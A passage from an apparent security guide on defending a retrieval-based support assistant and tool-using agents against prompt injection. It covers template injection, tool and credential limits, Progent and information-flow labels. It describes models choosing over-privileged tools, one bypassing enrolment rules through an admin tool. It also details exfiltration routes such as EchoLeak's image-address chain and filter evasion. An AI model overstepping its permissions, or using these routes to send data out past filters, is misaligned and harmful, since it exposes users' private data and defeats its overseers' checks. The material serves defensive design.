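Filling the slot carelessly can let a retrieved chunk run as code, which is a more serious problem than a confused model. Template languages such as Jinja2 evaluate expressions, so a template can look up a customer's name or loop over a list of chunks. In the safe arrangement, the engine reads the reviewed template and inserts each chunk as a value, which it never evaluates. If application code instead joins the chunk to the template's text and then runs the engine on the result, the engine executes any expression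 in the chunk with the answering service's permissions, before the model receives the prompt.

This bug, template injection, often goes unnoticed in a second pass of the template engine. If one function fills in the ticket text and a later one runs the engine again to fill in today's date, the second run treats the ticket text as part of the template.

Unlike prompt injection, template injection can be fixed completely, because a template engine keeps code and values apart when developers call it correctly. The rule for reviewers is that only files from the signed package may be passed to the engine as templates. Running the engine in a restricted mode, without access to files or credentials, limits the damage if someone breaks this rule.

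If a ticket contains markers that separate roles, such as the characters that open a system message, the host should encode them as ordinary text so that the customer cannot start a system message. Encoding does not stop text that only sounds like a system message, which is the problem Ye and colleagues measured.

### Delimiters, training and separate channels

Developers have several ways to keep the model from obeying instructions in the slot for outside text. Microsoft (2025) describes one family of methods called Spotlighting. The host can put a random delimiter before and after the outside text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it in a format the model can read, such as base64. In each case, the system prompt instructs the model not to obey text marked this way. A random delimiter is better than a fixed one because an attacker who knows the delimiter can write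 it into a document and make the slot appear to end early.

Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, one that makes an attack less likely to work. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Role training is also probabilistic, since some attacks still succeeded in tests. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on thousands of conflicts between a higher-ranked rule and a lower-ranked message. A second model rewrote the lower-ranked message until it fooled GPT-5-Mini, and a short program judged each response. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

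That is a large improvement for a small loss in chat quality, but 11.8% of those attacks still worked. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who filed 20 hostile tickets would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Newer models may resist more of them, but an attacker who learns from failures could also need fewer attempts.

Long prompts weaken the hierarchy further. In a small experiment, Kariyappa and Suh told the model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, inserted harmless exchanges, and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Ten long retrieved chunks might have a similar effect, although the experiment used only chat turns. The same model was almost always right when asked only whether the two instructions conflicted.

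They used that ability to build two monitors. One checks the prompt for conflicts while the model is answering, and the other checks the draft answer and has the model rewrite it if necessary. With GPT-5.3, the stronger monitor removed 86% of violations under fixed attacks but only 45% when the attacker adapted.

A more radical method, *ASIDE* (2025), changes the model itself. It rotates the input vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so that a word in a document no longer has the same vector as that word in an instruction. This removes the input overlap on which Pant and colleagues based their argument, and their proof covers only models without such an enforced separation. Without any safety training, ASIDE made prompt injection less successful in several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but did not eliminate it, since later layers can still act on what a data token means. The tests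 covered only single exchanges, and a company that rents a model through an API cannot add the rotation itself.

All of these methods change how often an attack succeeds, but one successful ticket could still cost the company €100,000 in refunds.

### When the host assigns the wrong role

Role training also assumes that the role is correct. He and colleagues tested six coding agents in August 2026 and found that the host program sometimes mistakenly presents text from a tool result as if the user had typed it. This can happen after an agent hands work to a second agent, saves a long-term goal or schedules a job. When it happened in tests, the resulting attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. All 13 attack goals were achievable on all six agents.

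Three of the products had a reviewing model that checks risky actions before they run, but it did not prevent the attacks. In one case it rated an action high risk and still approved it, because the record appeared to show that the user had asked for exactly that. The reviewing model and the model it checked both followed the instruction hierarchy correctly, but the attacker's text had been wrongly labelled as the user's.

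The host can prevent this with a rule that never gives text a higher role than it had when it first entered the system:

assigned role(c) ≤ original role(c), where tool < user < system.

Text that a model writes from several sources takes the lowest role held by any of them. Suppose the support assistant reads a ticket and schedules a check for the next morning. The host should store the employee's original request from the login session as the user's message and attach the model's note about the ticket as data. The model running the scheduled job is then less likely to act on the note, so it may sometimes have to ask the employee what to do.

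### How an answer sends data

A RAG system without tools can still leak data, because the displayed answer is a sink, a place where data can leave the system. Most chat applications turn Markdown, a formatting notation, into links and images. The reader's browser loads an image by requesting it from a web address, and whoever runs the server there can read the full address in a log. If hostile text makes the model write an image address that contains a customer's account number, the browser sends the number to that server as soon as the answer appears. A link leaks the number when the reader clicks it.

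Messaging apps remove the need for that click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page as soon as a message arrives to show a preview. The agent sends only text, and the app makes the request.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, used the image route. The research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the public record.

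The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company. Microsoft's prompt injection classifier let it through because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The email was long and covered many workplace topics, so after chunking, some part would match almost any question. When the recipient later asked Copilot about one of those topics, retrieval placed the email next to internal material.

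The model then followed the email's instructions, selected sensitive information from the rest of the prompt and wrote an image address containing it. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them. The last barrier was the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load material. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, so the browser's request reached the attacker through Teams. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer did not show where the instructions came from.

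| Stage | Defence that failed | Permission that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email enters the searchable mailbox | Injection classifier | Store outside mail in its own collection, which ordinary questions cannot search |
| Retrieval puts the email beside internal files | None, since the employee could read both | Search outside mail only on the user's explicit request, without internal files in the same prompt |
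| The model obeys the email | The model's training | None reliably, but a narrower task scope leaves less in the prompt to take |
| The answer contains an outside address | Link filter | Do not let the model write addresses |
| The browser loads the image | The site list, through its Teams entry | Do not load images from answers automatically |
| Teams passes the request on | The site list again | Exclude any service that fetches other addresses |

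Retrieval permissions based only on the reader's identity would not have helped, because the employee was entitled to read everything in the prompt. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a more privileged one to reach protected data, which is the confused deputy problem again.

Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak fails by design if email from unknown senders is never used to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table of defences, they rate an internal-only default as unable to stop the final leak. The two statements are consistent if a user can override the default, because a request to summarise new mail would still bring in the outside email. The ratings are theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack.

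Aim's pages also differ on what customers could have done. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, whereas Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting should have blocked the retrieval stage, but Copilot could then no longer help with mail from customers and suppliers. The limits on addresses and images don't have this drawback, and they work whichever email the user asks about.

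### Plain text, fixed schemas and destination lists

The simplest limit is to display the answer as plain text, so that the browser shows an image's address instead of requesting the image. The reader then loses headings, tables and clickable sources. Plain text is not enough in a messaging app, which may turn any address into a link and fetch a preview. The operator has to turn previews off, as PromptArmor recommends for agents on Telegram, or have the host remove addresses before sending the answer.

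A fixed output schema allows answers to include useful links without letting the model write them. The model fills in named fields, and the host rejects any output that doesn't fit. The support assistant's fields could be a text field, up to three document numbers and one of five statuses. The host checks that each document number belongs to a chunk it retrieved for this request, then builds the link itself. OpenAI recommends such schemas because they remove free-form channels, but cautions that some risk remains.

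A field with a fixed set of n values can still leak up to log₂ n bits. For the status field, that is about 2.3 bits, far too little for a contract or an access token, and only someone who can see the status receives them. The text field could carry the whole contract, so the application should still display it as plain text.

Some products have to show outside images or links, and their designers usually turn to an allowlist of permitted destinations. EchoLeak shows one way for a permitted domain to relay data, and there are others:

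- Ownership can lapse. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed that Salesforce's Agentforce had trusted a domain that had expired and was for sale for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could submit hostile text through a public sales form, wait for an employee to ask the agent about it, and receive customer data as part of an image request. Salesforce corrected its list and, as Willison reports, began checking the links that the agent generates.
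- Some permitted sites let anyone receive data. The default list for the browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding product, included a public service for logging web requests, as Willison also describes.
- A permitted site can redirect the browser to another one. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as a reason not to judge an address by its domain alone.

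Fixing one route for data leaks does not close the others. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (April 2026) recorded that Capsule Security had found further leaks through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies issued patches.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses that are already public. The agent may load these automatically, since an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. For any other address, the agent looks for a different source or the user sees a warning.

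A patient attacker could still send data through the choice of address. With ten public pages, one for each digit, six requests would spell out a six-digit code. Each request to one of N known pages can carry log₂ N bits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests caching pages for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, which makes repeated characters harder to send. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or use it.

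| Display rule | What it blocks | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Images and clickable links | Previews in messaging apps, and addresses that a reader copies | No formatting or linked sources |
| Fixed schema, with links built by the host | Every address the model writes in a link field | Free-text fields, and the choice among permitted values | Developers must plan the form of each answer |
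| Allowlist of domains | Requests to unlisted sites | Relays, redirects, expired domains and public logging services | Regular checks of every entry |
| Exact public addresses only | New addresses that contain private data | Signals through the choice of page | An independent index of the web |

A content security policy is a useful backstop for any of these, because the browser enforces it even if the host's filter has a bug. A policy that limits images does not control which links a reader can click, so it cannot replace the other rules.

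The support assistant draws on the company's own manuals and does not need outside images. It would be well suited to a fixed schema with links supplied by the host, plain text for everything else, and a policy that permits images only from the company's own site. Hostile text could then no longer cause the display to contact an outside server.

The model could still put data in the reply itself. Customer 7 wrote the ticket and will read the response, so if the prompt contained a staff-only note, the model could repeat the note in plain words, and the display rules would not prevent that. The host therefore has to build customer-facing replies only from material the customer may see, as Liu's audience rule does for memory. If an employee needs internal notes to solve the problem, the assistant can show its analysis only to the employee and then draft the reply in a fresh prompt without the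 notes. Microsoft adds a human check at this point in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user has to approve and send it.

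## Limiting which tools can be called, with what arguments and on whose authority

Display rules don't restrict the support assistant's refund tool, so one hostile ticket can still cost the company €100,000 a session. The host can intervene when it lists the tools in the prompt, when the model requests a call, when it checks the arguments and when it attaches a credential. All four controls should run on the company's server, where a customer can't switch them off.

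### Which tools the model sees

Most tickets don't involve money. When a customer has forgotten a password, the host can leave the refund tool out of the definitions it gives the model. The host can choose which tools to include based on the ticket's category, as long as the customer picks that category from a menu or an employee assigns it, rather than a model inferring it from the ticket. A hostile customer can still pick "refund" from the menu, so this limit only protects tickets in other categories.

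Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, choose the list again at every step. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces, a risk level and a set of authorisation facts. Reading is low risk, while sending, deleting, sharing and paying are high risk. The host shows a risky tool only if it comes next on the cheapest route to the goal and

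α ⊆ s,

where α is the tool's set of authorisation facts and s the set of facts established so far. For the refund tool, α might contain "an employee approved this refund". Until that fact is in s, the tool stays out of the prompt.

The cost of a route adds a penalty for risk to the number of steps:

score = steps + λ × (total risk),

with a risk of 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. At λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the system prefers a safe route even if it is seven steps longer.

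Iyer and Babu tested this on an invented set of 100 tools for email, files and calendars. They scripted their agent to obey every injected instruction whose target tool was visible, which is the worst case for any defence.

| Tools the host shows | Average number of risky tools visible | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
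| Every tool whose inputs are available | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next tool on the route, if authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks. An attacker who writes an email wants the email tools, and keyword matching leaves those visible when the task involves email.

Seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, produced the same 25% and 0%. This agreement probably reflects the test set-up more than the models. The filter often left only one tool visible, and the test forced models to pick a tool if their interface supported it, so they had little chance to refuse.

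The zero holds only if the host rejects calls to hidden tools, because a model can write any tool name it has read in a document. Hostile text must also be unable to create an authorisation fact, and Iyer and Babu show that the defence fails if it can. Their own benchmark uses a rather loose rule, since reading an email is enough to mark its deletion as approved. They specify that such facts should come from verified metadata or a user's explicit action, but a designer who copied the benchmark's table might unlock refunds whenever the assistant opened a ticket. For the refund tool, the fact should come from a button that only a signed-in employee can press.

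### Which calls may run at this step

The list in the prompt can be out of date by the time the model makes a call. An employee may have withdrawn the approval, or an earlier call may already have paid the customer. The host must therefore check each call again immediately before executing it, as complete mediation requires.

Surapani and colleagues center their review on the decision to allow a tool call. They separate the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where each piece of text came from, and the decision requires both. For example, an employee may be entitled to issue refunds, but the system should not issue one on the employee's authority merely because of an instruction in a ticket.

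The host can keep a short record for each ticket, which the model cannot edit: order found, refund approved, refund paid. A refund may run only after approval is recorded and before payment is recorded. The authority then comes from the employee's approval, whatever the ticket contains. Blocking refunds whenever the prompt contains tainted text would be simpler, but it would block every refund, because the assistant has to read the ticket to know what went wrong.

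### Which argument values the host accepts

An approved refund can still go to the wrong order or be a hundred times too large. The agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited do not check argument values by default, so the company has to write this check itself.

The safest argument is one that the model never fills in. The ticketing system already knows which order the ticket concerns, because the customer selected it from their own orders after logging in. The host can supply that number and show the model a refund tool whose only argument is the amount. The tool needs no account number either, since the money can go back to the original payment method. The resulting rule is this ticket's order, at most €50, once:

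```
when the model requests refund(amount) for ticket T:

    order = T.order      # from the ticketing system, not the ticket's text

    allow the call only if
        a signed-in employee has approved a refund for T
        and order belongs to T.customer
        and amount is above €0 and at most €50
        and amount is at most what the customer paid
        and nobody has refunded this order before

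    in every other case, block it

    record the refund, then pay the original payment method
```

The €50 cap alone would reduce the worst case from €100,000 to 20 × €50 = €1,000 a session. Allowing only one refund reduces it to €50. The one-refund limit has to apply to each order, because if it applied to each session, someone who filed 30 tickets about one order could collect €1,500.

Ensuring that a refund is paid only once takes more care than enforcing the other conditions. If the model requests the same refund twice at the same moment, both checks may run before either payment appears in the records. The host should therefore check and record the refund in a single database transaction, so that the check for the second request finds the first. The confirmation of a successful payment can also get lost. If the host then retries with the same reference number, the payment service can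 recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice.

Larger refunds go to an employee, who issues them in the ordinary payment system. This means some customers will wait longer. Tests should measure how often the rule blocks a refund the company would have wanted to pay.

Other tools need the same ownership check. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes servers that return an identifier, such as a shopping cart number, and accept it as an argument in later calls. A server that acts on any valid number lets one user open another's cart. The document recommends storing each identifier with its owner, and taking the owner's name from the verified login, never from the call.

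Free text is much harder to restrict. A rule can allow the support assistant to email only the ticket's author, but it can't easily determine whether the body contains something the author should not read.

### Whose credential executes the call

If the host accepts a €30 refund and sends the request to the payment service using the shared service account, the assistant becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. A bug in the host's rule then exposes all 20 customers' orders.

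Forwarding the employee's own login token identifies the employee to the payment service, but the login system issued that token for use with the assistant. If the payment service accepts it anyway, other services may too, and anyone who breaks into one of them can use the token at the rest. The Model Context Protocol's guidance calls this token passthrough and warns that the receiving service may treat the token as already validated by the sender. This recreates the confused deputy, since the service acts on authority that nobody granted for this purpose. Token passthrough can also bypass rate limits and leave the wrong identity in the logs.

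A delegated token avoids both problems. It comes from OAuth, the standard by which one program gets limited access to a person's account at another service without learning the password. An OAuth token can specify its audience (the service that should accept it), its scopes (the operations it permits) and an expiry time. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another. For the refund, the exchange would work like this:

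1. The employee signs in, and the host receives a token whose audience is the support assistant.
2. The host sends this token to the company's authorisation server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the payment service with the scope "create refund".
3. The authorisation server checks that this employee may issue refunds and that the assistant may act for the employee. It then issues a token that lasts a few minutes.
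4. The host attaches the new token to the call. The model never receives it.
5. The payment service checks the audience, scope, expiry time and employee before it pays.

The standard covers both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the employee, so the payment service cannot detect that software made the request. Delegation adds the assistant's identity to the token, so the service can set a lower limit for refunds that arrive through the assistant and an investigator can find those refunds later.

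| Credential on the refund request | What the payment service can check | What an attacker gains by stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | That the assistant is calling | Refunds for all 20 customers, until someone changes the key |
| The employee's forwarded token | The employee's name | The employee's access to every service that accepts the token |
| A delegated token from an exchange | The employee, the assistant, the service and the operation | Refunds that this employee may issue, for a few minutes |

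The argument rule is still needed with a delegated token, because a scope such as "create refund" usually covers any order and amount. Without the rule, a hostile ticket could get the wrong order or amount refunded on the employee's authority. Ideally the payment service would also enforce the €50 limit, in case the host's check has a bug.

Standards are less settled for longer chains of programs, such as when a request passes from the employee to the assistant, then to a separate tool server and on to the payment service. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, McGuinness (2026) separates three identities in the token: the person who authorises the request, the actor that uses the authority, and the client program registered with the authorisation server. Existing standards have the components for this but no consistent way to combine them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues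 (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a token can already list earlier actors, but that there are no common rules for validating the list. Companies that connect several suppliers' agents must therefore agree on these rules themselves.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, so the protocol's token rules affect many systems. The 28 July 2026 version requires most of what the refund example needs.

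The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification requires a client to name the target server when it requests a token, and to send the token with every request. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the server needs to call another service, such as the payment system, the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token and forbids it from passing on the one it received. Short token lifetimes are only recommended.

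*Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, the design record of an MCP server for the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, reports that the server had been forwarding its clients' tokens to Nextcloud. The planned fix checks every token's audience and offers two modes. By default, one token lists both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences. In the optional mode, the server exchanges the client's token for a second one. Exchange fits the July 2026 rules better, and a thief who stole a token from the MCP server could not use it directly at Nextcloud.

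A server can also become a confused deputy at the consent screen. Suppose an MCP server connects users to an outside file store, where it has registered under a single identity. After a user approves that identity, the file store sets a cookie that lets the user bypass the consent screen next time. If the MCP server lets anyone register a new client program, an attacker can register one and send the user a link. When the user opens the link, the cookie bypasses the consent screen and the attacker's program gets access in the user's name. The rules therefore require such a server to get the user's consent for each new client program before it contacts the outside service.

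The specification leaves some gaps for a designer to close:

- Authorisation is optional, and the rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from its surroundings, which in practice may mean a shared key.
- Permissions tend to accumulate. When a call fails for lack of a scope, the client should request a new token with the missing scope and all the earlier ones. After a day of mixed tickets, an employee's token could cover everything the assistant did that day. The host can prevent this by starting each ticket with a new, minimal token.
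- The tokens limit operations but do not require any check on argument values.

An extension to the Model Context Protocol for companies moves the consent decision from users to administrators. The company's login system signs a short-lived statement that a certain user may reach a certain server through a certain client, and the client trades it for an access token, according to the protocol's software documentation. The extension became stable in June 2026, according to the login software company WorkOS, and Atlassian offers it in a private beta. It gives the security team one place to grant and withdraw access to a server, but it does not determine whether a particular action, such as a refund, is appropriate.

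### Progent: rules that a model drafts

The company can write the refund rule by hand because refund tickets are similar. An agent that accepts open-ended requests would need new rules for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to draft the rules and ordinary code to enforce them.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. When the agent requests a call, Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent then receives an error message that explains why the call was blocked and suggests trying another way.

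In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy changes as the agent works:

1. Before the agent reads anything, the drafting model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The drafting model proposes three more tools, for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting a message. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
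3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the drafting model proposes to allow messages to that name only. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains hostile text that asks the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the hostile text also fools the drafting model into proposing such a rule, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval.

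The drafting model does not make the distinction between narrowing and expansion. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ allows and P does not. If P allows refunds up to €50 and P′ allows them up to €30, it finds none. If P′ allows them up to €80, then €60 is an example, and the update has to wait. Replacing one permitted order with another also counts as an expansion, because the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked, even though the number of permitted orders stays the same.

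Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. As a further precaution, before seeing a call's result, the drafting model decides whether the call could justify an update, and it reads the result only if so.

In tests with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that drafted policies, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the policy updates were expansions that needed approval.

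These large reductions are not evidence for monotonic confinement, because the main tests automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver identified expansions but didn't stop any. The improvement came from blocking calls by default and from a drafting model that mostly resisted the attacks. The initial policy accounted for most of the improvement, cutting successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. Denying every expansion was slightly safer than approving them all, and careful human review brought the rate to 0%.

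### Where drafted rules can fail

Confinement compares each policy with the one before it, so it gives no protection against an initial policy that is too broad. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign. That is reasonable for an employee but not for a customer who uses the assistant directly, because the customer's demand for a €5,000 refund could produce a policy that allows it.

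In Progent, the company can set its own limits as fixed generic policies, which take priority over the drafted ones. However, if a generic policy explicitly allows a call, Progent runs it without checking the task's policy. A generic rule that allowed refunds up to €50 would therefore allow them even during a password reset. The company should instead forbid refunds above €50 and let the task's policy determine whether smaller ones are necessary.

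A drafting model can also select the wrong tool. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew the trusted tools reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

How well approval works depends on the reviewer. The reviewer in the 0% result never allowed money transfers to arbitrary recipients and always rejected a malicious address. A busy support employee might be less strict. The 6% is a share of updates, not tasks, so a support assistant handling 400 tickets a day with five updates each would produce 120 approval requests daily, enough for people to start approving them without reading.

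An attacker can also target the approval process itself. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed for Progent, including instructions to the drafting model to permit more tools and an automated search for effective wording. With every expansion approved, these raised the attack success rate only slightly. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the drafting model, and earlier defences have failed against attackers who had more time to adapt.

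Progent does not aim to prevent harm from calls whose arguments are permitted. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo tasks in which hostile text steers a travel agent towards another legitimate hotel, because the user's task might need every call in such an attack. Similarly, a customer can lie to the support assistant about a damaged parcel and receive €50, and an agent can post an attacker's false claims to the right Slack account.

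Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, so they can cap each refund at €50 but can't limit the number of refunds. The drafting model could remove the refund tool after the first payment, but nothing guarantees that it will. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorisation. A counter in the database is enough for one refund tool, but a limit that covers many tools and agents is much harder because someone has to decide which actions add up to the same harm.

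### Training models to choose weaker tools

When two permitted tools can do the same job, the model still chooses which one to use. The support assistant might have one tool that updates a delivery address and another that edits any customer record. Either could correct a misspelt street name, but a mistake with the second could do far more damage.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how models choose between tools with narrow and broad privileges. Six of the 11 models tested often picked an over-privileged tool. The paper's benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and education, none of which involves an attacker. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary fault, such as a connection error,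 but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses a broad tool within five turns, before it has tried all the narrow ones.

The rate ranged from below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to their tested models.

GPT-5.2 mostly chose a broad tool after narrower ones had failed. It did so immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. Without the failures, its rate would have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-4B tried to enrol a student through the normal service, received a temporary error, and switched straight to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

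General safety training did not reliably help. One method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is evidently a separate skill from completing harmless ones with limited power.

A system prompt that told models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before moving to broader ones reduced the rate, but less so after failures. Training was more effective. It first showed models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward success with narrow tools and penalise moving to broad ones too early. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. A smaller Qwen model that reasons before it acts reached 18.9%.

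Even after training, these models chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed in roughly one scenario in five or more. A host that blocks the broader tool prevents this for any model. Training is useful when the host cannot know in advance which tool a task needs, and it reduces the number of blocked calls and approval requests. Training is a poor defence against hostile text, which ToolPrivBench does not test.

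The results also suggest a small change to the host, which could retry temporary failures before reporting them to the model. The model would then receive fewer of the errors that prompt it to look for a more powerful tool. In ToolPrivBench, a single automatic retry would have hidden every such error. Permission errors need different treatment because a retry cannot fix them. Progent's default message encourages the agent to try other tools, which is helpful if the remaining tools are narrow. If one of them is an unrestricted record editor, the same message could lead the model to use it, so the host should hide or block that tool before it starts denying calls to the others.

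## When separately limited planes still combine into a leak

Suppose the company has applied all the limits described so far to the support assistant. An employee opens a ticket from customer 7 about a faulty sensor and asks the assistant whether other customers have reported the same fault. Answering requires a wider search, so the employee also approves access to customer 12's tickets. Retrieval returns a report in which customer 12 describes the fault and names the factory where it happened. The assistant shows the employee a summary, then emails customer 7 a reply that mentions customer 12's factory.

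Every check passed, because the employee is allowed to read both customers' tickets, the summary appeared only on the employee's screen, and the email tool is allowed to write to a ticket's author. Hostile text in the ticket may have led the model to add the extra detail, or the model may have included it as useful context. The leak occurred because data could pass from the search to the email, a route that no single check covers.

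### Three conditions and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Instructions in the untrusted content can make the model send the private data to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. GitHub's MCP server alone provided all three, since it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and open pull requests that exposed that code.

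Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed nearly all the known cases in their own products, usually by closing the outgoing channel. People who mix tools from several suppliers have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, turns this into a limit for each session. An agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule also covers harmful actions, such as an improper refund, while Willison's list covers only data theft.

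Both are good for a quick design review, but the support assistant fails both because its job is to read tickets, search customer records and send replies. An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public help page has no private data, but a hostile comment could make it publish a false refund period. Counting the properties session by session can also miss untrusted input that comes from memory, such as a note saved from an earlier ticket. Applying the rule properly therefore requires recording where each piece of text came from.

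### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps such a record by attaching labels to each value. Software combines the labels whenever it combines values, and the host checks them at every sink. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, which dates from the 1970s, to agents that call tools.

A secrecy label lists who may read a value, and a trust label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. A value derived from several others is available only to readers allowed to see all of them, as with Liu's memory summaries, and it is trusted only if all of them are. The host can't tell which parts of a prompt the model used, so the output normally inherits the combined labels of the whole prompt.

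The host sends an email only if

recipients ⊆ readers(body)

and the model chose to send it, and chose the recipient, from trusted text alone. Costa and colleagues explain what each condition contributes. With only the condition on readers, an attacker could still trigger emails, though none could reach someone who may not read the contents. With only the condition on trust, a trusted request could send anything to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it.

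Here is how the rule would treat two emails from the support assistant:

| | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | "Send customer 7 the reset steps and its order status" | "Which customers reported this fault?" |
| Text in the prompt | A manual passage (anyone may read it; trusted) and an order-status field (staff and customer 7; trusted) | Customer 7's ticket (staff and customer 7; untrusted) and customer 12's report (staff and customer 12; untrusted) |
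| Labels on the email | Staff and customer 7; trusted | Staff only; untrusted |
| Recipient | Customer 7 | Customer 7 |
| Reason | Customer 7 may read everything in it, and only trusted text led to it | Customer 7 may not read it, and untrusted text may have led to it |

The refused email fails both conditions, so it would still fail if the employee had explicitly asked the assistant to send it.

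The allowed email is a fairly easy case because the assistant never had to read the ticket. Once the assistant reads it, the prompt is untrusted, and the host would have to refuse even a harmless reply to the customer who wrote the ticket. A practical design has to separate the decision to reply from the text of the reply.

### The two-model pattern

Willison proposed a way to do this in 2023. A planning model can call tools but reads only trusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For a ticket, the steps would be:

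1. The employee clicks "reply", and the planner asks the quarantined model to draft an answer from the ticket and the manual.
2. The host stores the draft in a variable, draft_1, without showing the text to the planner.
3. The planner requests an email with draft_1 as its body and the ticket's author as its recipient.
4. The host checks who may read the draft, inserts the text and sends the email.

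The ticket can still spoil the draft, for instance by making it empty or false, but it cannot choose another tool or recipient.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls completes it whatever the data contains. If Sol(d) is the set of call sequences that complete the task on data d, the condition is

⋂ Sol(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

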